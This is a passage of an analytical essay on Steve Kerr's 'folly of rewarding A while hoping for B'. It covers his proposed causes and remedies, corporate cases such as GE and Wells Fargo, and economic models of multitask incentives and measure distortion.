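In the 1975 article, Kerr considered three remedies. An organization could hire only people whose goals already matched its own, train people until their goals matched, or change the reward system. He thought the first two were unlikely to work because research gave little reason to trust selection methods or training programs. He kept only the third in the 1995 version.

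Dropping selection may have been a mistake. The caseworkers in Corpus Christi helped the most disadvantaged applicants despite their center's bonuses, which suggests that it matters whom an organization hires. An employer can gain something from choosing people who care about the work, even without a perfect test of their motives.

Kerr advises managers who want to change the reward system to start by finding out what the organization rewards now, and he predicts that they will be surprised. He gives no method for finding out, even though the survey he had just cut was one. Employees had reported in that survey what they expected to earn approval for, and their answers showed that the trouble was in the lower ranks of one division.

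Kerr later gave two examples of changing a reward. Greiner (2003), in *Steve Kerr and His Years with Jack Welch at GE*, interviewed him about General Electric, where he had worked with Welch, the chief executive, for 11 years. GE wanted its departments to sell one another's products, but two departments sharing a commission of, say, $110,000 fought over whether to split it 80 to 20 or 50 to 50. Welch decided to pay each department the full amount. In the other example, Kerr was organizing the Academy of Management's annual program and reserved a quarter of the time he controlled for sessions that two or more divisions had submitted together. Divisions that specialized in different subjects then began to submit joint proposals.

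Kerr reports no results for either scheme beyond the joint proposals, and both encourage the pretending he warned about in 1975. Welch's rule doubles the cost of a shared sale to $220,000. It also lets a department name a partner that did nothing, at no cost to itself, in return for the same favor later. Two divisions of the Academy can put their names on one proposal and still plan their halves separately. The schemes may still have worked well, but someone would have had to examine the sales and the sessions to find out.

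### The executives' poll

The *Academy of Management Executive* republished the article with a short item beside it called *More on the folly*. In November 1994, Kathy Dechant and Jack Veiga had asked the journal's panel of executive advisers whether the folly was still around. Ninety percent of those who answered said it was still prevalent in American companies, and over half said it was widespread in their own.

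Several of the executives gave examples from their companies. Some companies hoped for teamwork but rewarded the best team members, or hoped for innovation and risk-taking but rewarded proven methods and avoiding mistakes. Others wanted managers to develop their people skills but rewarded technical achievement, or wanted employees to have more say but rewarded tight control. One company hoped for high achievement but rewarded "another year's effort", much as the insurance firm did with its 4 percent.

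The editors sorted the panel's answers about what kept companies from fixing the folly into three groups. Companies could not break old habits in pay and recognition, partly because workers felt entitled to what they had and managers wouldn't commit to an overhaul. Companies also lacked a view of the whole organization, so each unit improved its own results at the others' expense. Finally, managers and shareholders focused on short-term results.

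The editors call the poll informal, and it is weak evidence. They don't say how they worded the questions or how many executives answered, so the 90 percent could be 18 people out of 20. The panelists were interested enough in management research to advise a journal, and they were answering questions about a famous article that the journal was about to celebrate. "Prevalent" and "widespread" could also mean almost anything to an executive who has the weak reading of the folly in mind, where A need only differ from B.

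The lower figure is probably more useful, because executives know their own companies better than they know American business in general. The poll shows that some senior people recognized the problem at their own companies and could name examples of it. Neither figure supports the editors' view that what was true two decades earlier was still true, because nobody had run a similar poll in 1975.

That fits poorly with Kerr's prediction that managers will be surprised by what their firms reward. By 2003 he had given up the idea behind it, telling Greiner that the article rested on the false assumption that such reward systems come from ignorance. People had read the article again and again and the follies continued, so he concluded that the cause had to be something "quirkier, or more deep-rooted in the human psyche".

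Kerr may have given up on ignorance as an explanation too quickly. The people who read the article are not always the people who set the rewards, and a manager can understand the folly in general without noticing that counting complaints gives her own clerks a reason to overpay. But ignorance can't explain why the executives who described their own companies' follies to the panel had not managed to end them.

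## Why do organizations reward behavior they do not want?

Kerr suggests four causes: fascination with an "objective" criterion, overemphasis on highly visible behavior, hypocrisy, and a concern for morality or equity rather than efficiency. He offers them cautiously because his cases varied so much that he found it hard to say what they had in common. He does not list ignorance, though it could also lead an organization to choose a bad measure.

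### Measures that look objective

Many managers want to judge people by a simple number. Kerr thought such numbers could work in the highly predictable parts of an organization but were likely to cause goal displacement anywhere else. One of his examples was an insurance firm's absence rule, which a supervisor could apply just by counting absences.

In 1975 Kerr also questioned whether these numbers are objective. Quoting an earlier article of his own, he argued that somebody makes subjective choices in advance about what to count and how much each item is worth, and that these choices aren't visible on the finished rating form. A scheme that awards 20 points for attendance and none for helping colleagues rests on an opinion, just as a supervisor's comment of "good worker" does, but employees see only the points. Kerr cut this passage in 1995, which is a pity, because it could help managers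 see where to look for the mistake.

In *Steve Kerr* (2024), a podcast interview with Aidan McCullen, Kerr describes a choice of this kind at General Electric. Managers had to deliver giant turbines on schedule, and "delivered" meant that a turbine had left company property. At the end of a quarter, they sent unfinished turbines to the loading dock and put them on a train that wasn't going anywhere, where workers finished them. Anyone could check whether a turbine had left the property, but somebody had chosen to count that instead of its arrival at the customer's plant in working order.

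In *Organizational Rewards*, an article from his years at GE, Kerr was more hopeful about measurement. He argued that a company should define what it wants, then measure it, and only then reward it. He claimed that "anything that can be measured can be rewarded", and that anything a company defines in terms of specific actions can be measured. If colleagues, customers and suppliers can't tell whether the company has reached a goal, he thought, it either hasn't defined the goal properly or should ask why it wants it. This is good advice against vague mission statements, but it doesn't deal with the problem he had raised in 1975, because a clear definition can still be the wrong one, as "left company property" was.

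In the same article, Kerr supports his view that measures should come before rewards with the story of a very large insurance company. It may be the one he described in 1975. The company had poor measures and gave good and bad workers nearly the same raise, so nobody manipulated the numbers. Then it made the rewards more attractive without fixing the measures, and employees began to compete in harmful ways and manipulate the numbers. We would expect this from Kerr's 1975 account of the clerks who ignored a raise of 1 percent, but he gives no figures.

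Kerr's other example is wrong. He writes that President Jimmy Carter's plan for merit pay in the civil service "went nowhere" because no measures of merit existed. But Congress approved merit pay for mid-level federal managers in 1978, and it took effect in 1981. It worked so badly that Congress replaced it in 1984, and that failure supports his argument better than his own account does.

### Behavior that is easy to see

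Organizations can reward what is visible even when they don't count anything. Kerr's main example is professors, whose publications are easier to see than good teaching. Economists later built the same idea into their model of how people divide their effort between tasks.

Kerr applies the same idea to doctors, whose missed diagnoses are easier to see than their false alarms. A sick patient wrongly sent home gets worse and comes back, or sues. A healthy patient who takes unnecessary pills stays healthy and may even thank the doctor. A doctor who cares only about accuracy will therefore hear about more missed illnesses than false alarms, and could drift toward false alarms even without considering fees or lawsuits.

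Prevention can also go unrewarded because people don't see the damage it prevents. Kerr remarks in the 2024 interview that doing a job right sometimes means that nobody notices. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, which they could see arriving, but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

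### Hypocrisy and equity

One explanation is hypocrisy, in which rewarders say they want B but are content with A. In 1975 Kerr suspected this of the manufacturer's managers, who complained about flattery. He also suspected it of politicians who left the penalties for pollution low, and of top managers who never rewarded anyone for evaluating a training program.

In 1995 Kerr replaced these examples with one about judges. In many American jurisdictions, he writes, defense lawyers provide most of the money for judges' election campaigns, while the law bars prosecutors from contributing. This gives judges little incentive to be "tough on crime", as their campaigns promise they will be.

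The judges may be hypocrites, but they receive the reward rather than give it. The defense lawyers who pay for the campaigns never claimed to want tough judges, so they aren't hypocrites. The voters who do want tough judges can reward them with votes, and judges seem to respond. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman (2013) found that judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10 percent longer shortly before an election than shortly after one.

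When equity is the cause, the rewarder puts fairness or duty ahead of efficiency. The Fisher College of Business gives the example of a leader who feels obliged to give every follower's project equal time instead of concentrating on the most important one. Kerr's example is the fixed tour of duty in Vietnam, which spread the danger among more men. He allows that this may have outweighed the advantage of keeping soldiers in combat until the war ended. But the army's choice between fairness and efficiency was less stark than this implies, because its psychiatrists had warned in 1946 that infantrymen who stayed in combat indefinitely would break down.

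In 1995 Kerr added the Americans with Disabilities Act and President Clinton's 1994 health plan as "outstanding examples" of systems that reward inefficiency for the sake of some higher objective. He didn't explain how either one rewards inefficiency, and Congress never passed the health plan.

The causes can be hard to tell apart. Kerr blamed the insurance firm's absence rule on a fascination with numbers, but a manager who had seen supervisors excuse their favorites might have chosen the rule because it treated everybody alike.

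### The paragraph Kerr deleted

The 1975 article followed the four causes with a short paragraph that Kerr left out in 1995. In it, he wrote that only the first two causes, objective criteria and visible behavior, lead a system to reward something the rewarder doesn't want. Under the other two, the rewarder gets what it wants, and the system seems fouled up only to certain other people.

| Cause | Cases Kerr placed under it in 1975 | Who would call the system fouled up |
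|---|---|---|
| Objective criterion | The insurance firm's absence rule; job counselors | The rewarder |
| Visible behavior | Professors; athletes; doctors | The rewarder |
| Hypocrisy | Flattery at the manufacturer; low penalties for pollution; training that nobody evaluates | People who believe what the rewarder says in public |
| Equity | Vague candidates; the tour of duty in Vietnam | People who put efficiency first |

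Kerr said that hypocrisy or equity may explain five of the ten cases, and he named no cause for some others, such as budgets, orphanages and grades. If he was right about the five, the rewarder made no error in them, and they don't meet his own definition of a fouled-up system, in which the rewarder is trying to discourage A. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, go further and argue that organizations with contradictory goals often need rewards of this kind.

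The 1995 version still mentions that a hypocritical rewarder may be getting the behavior it wants. But without the deleted paragraph, a reader could easily take all four causes to be ways of making the same mistake.

In 2003, Kerr was puzzled that people kept reading the article and yet the follies continued. The paragraph also suggests a possible explanation, which is that some readers were satisfied with the behavior they were getting. An executive who privately likes agreement has no reason to stop rewarding it, even after reading that this is a folly.

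Kerr's scheme treats the rewarder as a single person with a single set of wishes, but in many of his cases the person who hopes for a behavior does not set the rewards. The basketball coach wants passing, but the owner sets the salaries. Top managers at the manufacturer may sincerely have disliked flattery while supervisors several levels below them rewarded it. The company could therefore have rewarded flattery without anyone being a hypocrite or misjudging what their own rewards encouraged.

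### How to tell hypocrisy from a mistake

An obvious test of whether a manager rewards A by mistake is to see whether they change the system after learning what it does. A manager who likes A will find reasons to wait.

Wells Fargo, an American bank, shows why the test is hard to apply. The bank set its branch employees aggressive sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. According to Ethical Systems' *How to Avoid Becoming the Next Wells Fargo*, the bank fired more than 5,300 employees over accounts they opened between 2011 and 2016, but the problem probably went back to at least 2002. In 2004 an internal investigator warned of a steep rise in such cases and suggested lowering or dropping the targets. The bank kept them until autumn 2016, after regulators had fined it and the scandal had become public.

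*Wells Fargo is fined* (Hirschhorn, 2017) describes the testimony of John Stumpf, the bank's chief executive, to a Senate subcommittee. Stumpf denied that the bank had a deliberate scheme to increase its profits, and he said the employees it had fired "were dishonest, and that is not part of our culture." If he believed this, firing people would have seemed to him the right response to every warning. That could explain the twelve years of delay, which looks like hypocrisy. Kerr would call Stumpf's explanation "blaming the rat", a phrase he takes from Skinner, who shouted at his rats for misbehaving until he realized that they were responding sensibly to badly designed experiments.

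The branch division fired about 1 percent of its workforce for misconduct each year. The share of employees who committed misconduct was higher, because different people were fired each year and the bank presumably didn't catch everyone, but the 1 percent figure may have reassured managers that the other 99 percent were honest. In 2017 the bank's independent directors concluded that the root cause of the misconduct was the bank's sales culture and performance management system, together with pressure from managers.

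A manager's failure to act is weaker evidence of hypocrisy the more often honest managers would also fail to act. Suppose 90 percent of hypocrites would ignore a warning, but so would 60 percent of honest managers who had misdiagnosed the problem. If we initially thought the two explanations equally likely, an ignored warning would raise the probability of hypocrisy only from 50 to 60 percent.

A good test of whether managers want the behavior they say they hope for would need a private warning to someone with the power to change the reward. The person giving it would have to identify the reward as the cause and offer an affordable alternative. The warning would have to be private because even a hypocrite has good reason to change the system once the public knows about it. Wells Fargo dropped its sales goals in 2016, after the problem became public, so that decision is weak evidence of what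 its managers had wanted before. It also helps to see whether managers want to know how well their programs work. A manager who turns down a free and competent evaluation of her favorite training program probably doesn't want it evaluated.

A manager who cares about equity will keep a reward system even after being warned about the behavior it encourages, as will one who enjoys the flattery it brings him, but only the first can usually admit why. The army, for example, could say openly that a one-year tour shared the danger fairly.

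Later writers on the folly have taken more interest in motives. Wright, Hollwitz and colleagues (2018), in *40 years (and counting)*, recorded Kerr's own reflections on the article. A companion paper by Wright, Stackman and colleagues (2018), *Further thoughts on Kerr's "Folly" and repeat offenses*, discusses character, integrity, hypocrisy and psychopathy. Some rewarders are surely dishonest, but blaming a bad reward system on an executive's character without first asking what the executive gained from it repeats the mistake Stumpf made when he blamed his employees.

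### Selection, training and changing the reward

Kerr assumed that managers and their subordinates usually want different things, so he considered three remedies: selection, training and changing the reward. In 1975 he rejected selection and training because he found the research on them discouraging, though he noted that there was little research on training.

Selecting people whose goals partly match management's can be enough, although Kerr asked for a complete match. In the earlier example, the department head's motivation to save was 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 − 1 × 5) = −3.6. If she also took satisfaction in not wasting public money, and valued that at 5, the total would be 0.9 × (1 − 5 + 5) = 0.9, and she would make the savings while still caring a good deal about her budget.

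Employers can also learn something about motives before they hire. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked people in India to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Government nurses who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Such a test would be much less useful once applicants knew its purpose, so Kerr's doubts about selection are still partly justified.

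Muhammad Yasir Khan's experiment with community health workers in Pakistan bears directly on Kerr's argument about training. Some workers attended sessions that emphasized the program's mission, and others received a bonus for home visits. The bonus improved home visits, while the sessions also improved tasks that carried no bonus. Many of these workers probably cared about health already, so reminding them of that goal may have been easier than giving an insurance clerk a new one.

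In the 2024 interview, Kerr says that an organization sometimes has to replace people after trying to change them through training and development.

Kerr's 1975 article suggested three ways to change the reward, each posed as a question. What if Nixon's advisers had told him that he couldn't win without discussing the issues in detail? What if review boards checked doctors for false alarms and penalized these as well as missed illnesses? What if the president of XYZ had faced a fifty-fifty chance of five years in jail for polluting?

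These rewards might well have worked, but someone would have had to introduce them. If politicians kept the penalties for pollution low because they wanted them low, as Kerr suspected, they would not start jailing company presidents. An army that rotates soldiers for the sake of fairness would have to give up some of that fairness to follow his advice. A rewarder who has made a mistake can fix it by changing the reward. If the rewarder is a hypocrite, someone else has to change what the hypocrite gains from the system or take away the power to set the reward.

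### Is paying for a behavior enough to get it?

Manzoni (2008), in *On the folly of hoping for A*, objects to the idea that a company need only find the right behavior and pay for it. Kerr's advice can suggest this idea, but Manzoni aims his criticism mainly at later research on accounting and management control. He argues that much of that research reduced the reward system to incentive pay, left out managers' other ways of influencing behavior, and treated measuring and paying for a behavior as sufficient to produce it.

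Manzoni also warns that heavy reliance on incentives may be self-fulfilling. If a company treats its employees as though they care only about money, they may start to behave that way, which seems to prove the company right. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) found a similar effect in a laboratory experiment. One participant decided how many of 120 points to give to another, who could either require a minimum or trust the giver. When the minimum available was 10 points, givers gave an average of 17.5 points if it was imposed and 23 if they were trusted.

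Paying people for the desired behavior can also reduce it, because money can displace, or "crowd out", the motives they already have. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) sent Israeli high school students door to door to collect for charity. Students who received no pay collected an average of 239 shekels. Those promised 1 percent of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own money, averaged 154, and those promised 10 percent averaged 219.

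The economists Fuster and Meier describe how paying members of a group to contribute to a shared effort can lower contributions. People who contribute a lot are often angry at those who contribute little, and they punish them, even if only by showing disapproval. This keeps contributions up. A payment may make the generous members less angry, so they punish less and the others contribute less. An office where colleagues already frown on shirking could lose some of that pressure if it introduced a bonus.

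Payment doesn't always discourage people from doing something they are supposed to do for its own sake. Blood donation is the classic example. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American blood drives and found that offering gifts such as T-shirts and coupons attracted 15 to 20 percent more donors, although some came from neighboring drives. Managers should therefore check for crowding out, particularly if the payment is small, but they needn't avoid rewards in general. Kerr accepted that some people do B without a reward, but he didn't consider that a reward might stop them.

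### Punishing the behavior an organization wants

Skaggs, Manz and colleagues (2018), in *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A*, argue that organizations sometimes punish the behavior they want most (their A is Kerr's B). They think this deserves separate study because punishment isn't simply the reverse of reward. People pay more attention to bad consequences than to good ones, and the effects of bad ones probably last longer. Companies also tend to write down their rewards in detail but leave punishment to individual managers.

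The idea is older than their title suggests. Kerr had already described voters who punish candid politicians, and at the manufacturer he surveyed, more employees expected disapproval than approval for taking a sensible risk that failed.

There is some evidence that people cheat more to avoid a penalty than to earn a bonus. The trade magazine CFO reports on an experiment with 99 participants whose pay depended on scores they could inflate. Of the 27 who inflated their scores, 18 faced a penalty for low scores and nine were working for a bonus. The penalty group also inflated its scores by more, an average of 27 percent of the maximum compared with 12 percent for the bonus group. If the two groups were about the same size, chance would produce such a difference in the number of cheats about one time in 25. A company that punishes honest failure may therefore get more false reports of success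 as well as fewer attempts.

Punishment can also affect what onlookers think is right. In an experiment described by UCLA Anderson Review, researchers told participants that two of four acts, chosen at random, had led to punishment. Participants rated the punished acts as modestly more harmful than the others (36 versus 29 on a scale of 1 to 100) and modestly more wrong (40 versus 33.4). If the same thing happens at work, employees who see a colleague punished for a sensible risk may conclude that taking the risk was wrong, not just bad for the colleague's career.

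Kerr later used a survey that can reveal this kind of problem. He asked employees what would happen if they did things managers complained they didn't see enough of, such as bringing the boss unpleasant news. Employees could answer that the organization would reward it, approve of it, do nothing much or punish it, or that they had no idea. In the 2024 interview, he says that employees who expect punishment and those who have no idea behave much alike, because few people are curious enough to find out. If managers punish people informally and unpredictably, as Skaggs and colleagues believe, many employees will have no idea what to expect. A company could then discourage employees from bringing bad news without having punished anyone for it.

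## When does rewarding A harm B, and when is it sensible?

Kerr advised organizations to close the gap between A and B by changing the reward, which assumes they can reward B. A university can count a professor's articles but can't easily find out what her students will remember in ten years. In practice it may have to choose between paying for articles and paying everyone the same, and economists have worked out when each is better.

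### Two tasks, only one of them measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to explain why many employers paid fixed wages even where they had good measures of results, though existing theory implied that they should often tie pay to results. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and that incentive pay affects how people divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work.

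One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers may skip the teaching. They mention one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

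In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks. The principal values both but can measure only the first, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which another hour on each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of that task. C₁₂ is the rate at which it becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of the other task. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the error in the measure. A higher value of either makes the best bonus smaller, because the principal has to compensate the agent for an uncertain income.

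The numerator, which matters more here, is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort the agent withdraws from the second task for each unit she adds to the first. Suppose both tasks are equally valuable, so that B₁ and B₂ are 1, and ignore risk. If effort on the first task displaces none on the second, the ratio is 0 and the best bonus is 1. If each unit displaces half a unit, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is 0, even though the principal can measure the first task perfectly.

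The tasks may also help each other. If preparing a class for the test makes it easier to teach the class to think, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than it would be for the measured task alone. But if the unmeasured task is three times as valuable as the measured one and the displacement is one half, the best bonus is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. The principal would then do best to penalize good results on the measured task, although an agent who can easily make her results look worse would avoid the penalty.

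Flat pay works in this model only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker is happy to work up to some limit without a bonus. Otherwise, a fixed wage would produce no effort on either task. They also assume that within the limit she doesn't mind how she divides her time and will follow the principal's wishes.

### A professor's 40 hours

In a made-up university, a professor's week is worth 10 times the square root of her teaching hours plus 10 times the square root of her research hours, so the first few hours on each task are worth more than later ones. She is willing to work 40 hours for her salary, and the university can measure only research.

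If she divides her 40 hours evenly, the week is worth 10√20 + 10√20 = 89.4. If she spends them all on research, it is worth 10√40 = 63.2. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even a tiny bonus for research would move her from the even split to research alone, because without it she has no preference between the two tasks. The bonus might also make her work longer, but she would need 80 hours of research to match the value of the even split.

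This result depends on how much the bonus increases her hours. If she would work only 15 hours for a flat salary, split evenly, she would produce 54.8, less than with a bonus that gets her to do 40 hours of research. Output is the same under both arrangements if she would work 20 hours without the bonus. So in this example, rewarding research alone is worthwhile if it more than doubles her hours.

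The reward for research also does little harm if research is most of what the university wants. If research is worth three times as much per unit, so its value is 30 times the square root of the hours, the best week is 36 hours of research and 4 of teaching, which produces a value of 200. Research alone produces 189.7, which is 5 percent less but still more than the 178.9 she would produce by dividing her time evenly.

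Most professors would not abandon teaching completely for a small bonus. Suppose the professor cares about teaching half as much as the university pays her to care about research. She will teach for 8 hours and do research for 32. With the original values, that week is worth 84.9, fairly close to the best possible. Real universities are probably closer to this than to the extreme case, since professors at Rochester's business school did not stop doing research when the school began to give teaching more weight.

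### What happens when employers pay for one task

Fuhai Hong and colleagues (2018) tested the model in Chinese factories by offering workers a bonus for quantity while inspectors secretly checked quality. Workers produced more and quality fell, but the drop in quality was statistically significant only among workers whose basic pay was a flat rate. Those who already earned piece rates had presumably given up most of the quality they were willing to sacrifice for speed. The result suggests that a first bonus for quantity may harm quality more than an increase in an existing one.

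Experiments that rewarded teachers for test scores have had mixed results. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010) studied Kenyan schools that offered teachers prizes based on exam results. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to school more often, and the gains in scores faded after the program ended. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) studied Indian schools that paid teachers for improvements in mathematics and language. Students also improved in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. Perhaps children who read better learn more in every subject, or perhaps the teachers had been doing so little that they could work harder at everything.

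The Indian result counts against reading Kerr's article as a general warning against partial rewards, because a reward for A can increase B. To predict whether it will, we need to know what people give up to do more of A, not just that A and B differ.

### Protecting the task that nobody can measure

In the model, a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing what the agent could gain from doing something else. If nobody can measure the task, only the second method is left. Flat pay is one example, because it removes the gain from concentrating on the measured task.

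Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely write a penalty for lateness into a remodeling contract, although delays are common and commercial builders often accept such penalties. A commercial buyer can specify quality and check it. A homeowner who pays for speed may get less attention to detail, which she can't specify in a contract. They acknowledge that homeowners also change the design halfway through, which would cancel a deadline anyway.

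Employers can influence how people work by restricting what they do as well as by setting their pay. In the model, a salesperson on commission should have more freedom to make personal calls at work than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to get back to selling. On this account, some petty bureaucratic rules are a reasonable substitute for rewards that nobody could design well. But such rules can also do harm, as with Merton's officials, who came to value rules for their own sake.

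Another method is to give the agent the long-term value of the business. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, so they kept at least 90 percent of each additional dollar, before costs. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive. A franchisee who ruins the restaurant's reputation to get one good month bears the loss later, so the company can safely leave him with strong short-term incentives. A salaried manager with the same incentives could take the bonus and leave. This pattern fits the model well, but a company might also choose franchising for restaurants that are hard to supervise from headquarters.

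Finally, an employer can split the job. In the two-worker version of the model, the employer should give one worker the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other worker the remaining tasks and weak incentives. A university could do this by hiring some people only to teach and others only to do research. Splitting fails when the same action serves both purposes. A machinist's speed affects both quantity and quality, so the employer can't assign quality to someone else. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) describes this as the usual situation. Its example is a business school instructor who decides how much class discussion to allow. More discussion may help students understand the problem, but it may also divide the class and disrupt the lesson.

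### Incomplete rewards and rewards that work against the goal

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be risky, meaning it moves for reasons the agent doesn't control. It can also have the problem that concerns Kerr, distortion, which means it puts the wrong weights on what the agent does.

Suppose there are two tasks. Let f be the list of their values to the organization and g the list of their effects on the measure. If both tasks are equally valuable, f = (1, 1). If the measure counts only the first, g = (1, 0). The agent's cost is half the square of the effort on each task, so a bonus of b per unit of the measure leads her to put in effort of b × g. The organization's gain, after her costs, is

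b × (f·g) − ½ × b² × (g·g)

The dot means that we multiply the two lists item by item and add the results. The gain is largest when

b = (f·g) / (g·g)

The table applies the formula to four measures when f = (1, 1). The third column compares the organization's best result using the measure with the best it could achieve by rewarding both tasks correctly. The last column shows the organization's gain or loss, on the same scale, if it pays a bonus of 1.

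| Effect of each task on the measure (g) | Best bonus | Gain at the best bonus | Gain at a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): counts both | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0): ignores the second | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| (1, −1): falls when the second is done | 0 | 0% | −100% |
| (1, −2): falls twice as fast | −0.2 | 10% | −350% |

An organization that uses the incomplete measure (1, 0) gets only half of what it could, but it should still pay the full bonus. The measure (1, −1) works against half of the goal, and the best bonus is zero. With (1, −2), the organization should charge the agent for good results on that measure.

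Quarterly earnings can resemble (1, −1), because a plant manager can raise them by selling more or by skipping maintenance. The negative numbers hold only if she can actively run down the machines to improve her figures. If the worst she can do is leave them as they are, she puts no effort into maintenance, and the best bonus goes back to 1. Whether to give up on a measure therefore depends partly on whether people can improve it by damaging B or only by ignoring B.

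For (1, 0), a full bonus is best in Baker's simple case, but the best bonus may be zero in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because the two make different assumptions about effort. In the calculation above, work on the first task doesn't make the second harder, so paying for the first doesn't reduce work on the second. But a professor's hours are limited, and if each unit of effort she adds to research displaces one from teaching, a reward for research alone has the same effect as one that penalizes teaching.

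The formula also distinguishes Kerr's strict definition from the looser one. The budget case meets the strict definition. If spending is harmful and saving is valuable, f = (−1, 1). The measure counts only spending, so g = (1, 0) and the best bonus is −1. The government should charge departments for spending, and any reward for it has the wrong sign. Under the looser definition, the reward may have the right sign but be too large. Half of the pairs in Kerr's 1995 table fit only the looser definition, so they don't show that companies should stop paying for A.

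Risk doesn't change this conclusion. A noisy measure adds rσ² to the denominator of Baker's fraction, which moves the best bonus toward zero but never past it. The calculation also assumes that the organization knows f and g, which is a bigger difficulty in practice. The insurance firm in Kerr's article probably didn't know that its count of complaints rewarded overpayment.

A manager who suspects that a measure is distorted can correct it with her own judgment. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy opened their 1994 paper on subjective performance measures with well-known examples of the problem Kerr described. In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, they write that they would now add the mortgage brokers at Washington Mutual, an American bank, who earned rewards for writing subprime loans before the financial crisis of 2007–09. A supervisor who looked at the loans could have withheld a bonus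 from a broker whose borrowers were unlikely to repay.

No court can enforce a supervisor's promise to reward good judgment, so employees have to take it on trust. The 1994 paper showed that a fairly good objective measure can make such a promise less believable, because a firm that can fall back on the measure loses less by breaking its word.

### Boettger and Greer's defense

The economists above accept that the principal would reward B if it could. Boettger and Greer, who defend such rewards when an organization's goals contradict each other, name three conditions that require it to reward A while hoping for B:

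1. Its operative goals require practical activities that don't fit its official culture.
2. It is going through great change, and has to accept short-term inconsistencies for the sake of long-term ends.
3. Some conditions will always require a person to serve two masters.

Boettger and Greer's example of the first condition is a police department, which is officially a "crime fighting command bureaucracy" but also needs its officers to do a kind of social work. They argue that rewarding only the activities that support the department's official goals would harm both the force and the citizens it serves.

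Jeff Asher and Ben Horwitz (2020), in the New York Times, looked at records from several American police agencies and found that violent crime took up only about 4 percent of officers' time. A chief who rewarded only arrests would ignore most of what the public calls the police about.

Yet Kerr could accept all of this, since he himself distinguished official from operative goals. If the department wants its officers to settle family quarrels and rewards them for it, then it is rewarding B, and only someone who believed the official description would see a folly. Boettger and Greer have redescribed the case, but they also point out a danger in Kerr's advice. A manager who takes the official goal as B and rewards it faithfully could make things worse.

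Their second condition is a better reply to Kerr. In Eastern Europe in the early 1990s, a government that wanted a cleaner environment might still have supported a highly polluting factory for a while. On any single day, the policy rewards pollution. Over ten years, it might produce less pollution than closing the factory would if, say, the factory's earnings paid for cleaner equipment. Kerr's descriptions would not show this, because nearly all of them cover a single moment.

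But people could defend almost any bad reward in the same way. DuPont's managers could have said in 1984 that profits from Teflon would eventually pay for an incinerator. To tell a transition from an excuse, we would want the government to say in advance when the support will end and what the factory has to do by then. The XYZ Corporation had no such deadline, and neither do the departments that spend their whole budgets every year.

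The third condition describes what management writers call a matrix structure, in which each employee has two bosses. An engineer might answer to a product manager, who wants the new pump finished by June, and to the head of engineering, who wants every part tested twice. Boettger and Greer are surely right that nobody can make these demands perfectly consistent.

The company may still have reason to change its rewards. The professor with 40 hours can't spend 40 on research and 20 on teaching, whatever the university pays her, but the university can influence whether it gets a week worth 89.4 or one worth 63.2. Even when a conflict between goals is unavoidable, an organization may be able to avoid much of the loss from it. Both of the engineer's bosses also want what they reward, so that case fits only the looser definition of the folly.

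On balance, Boettger and Greer argue more convincingly against Kerr's remedy than against his diagnosis. They show that an organization can have good reasons not to match its rewards to its stated hopes, but not that Kerr's budget offices, insurance clerks or polluters had such reasons.

### Relying on people to be good

Boettger and Greer disagree more deeply with Kerr about who should deal with the conflict. They describe him as working toward an organization in which "no one needs goodness". They would rather teach people to handle inconsistent demands, and they think leaving goodness entirely to the organization demeans the people in it.

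The experiment with health workers in Pakistan gives this some support. If the professor in the example cared about teaching as much as she cared about the university's pay for research, she would divide her week evenly on her own, and the university could pay for research without losing any teaching.

In Chaigneau's (2026) model, a firm does best to hire managers who care more than it does about the results it can't measure well, and to tie their pay strongly to the results it can. The pay keeps them working on the measured results, and their own preferences stop them from neglecting the others. Chaigneau uses this to explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals may tie little of a chief executive's pay to those goals while hiring an executive who believes in them. This is sensible in the model, even though to an outsider the company seems to reward profit while hoping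 for responsibility.

This is probably the best case for deliberately rewarding A while hoping for B. It also revives selection, a remedy that Kerr rejected. But a company that only wants to look responsible would also talk about the environment and pay its chief executive for profit. We could tell it from a sincere company only by checking whether the chief executive really has unusual preferences, and executives have good reason to pretend they do.

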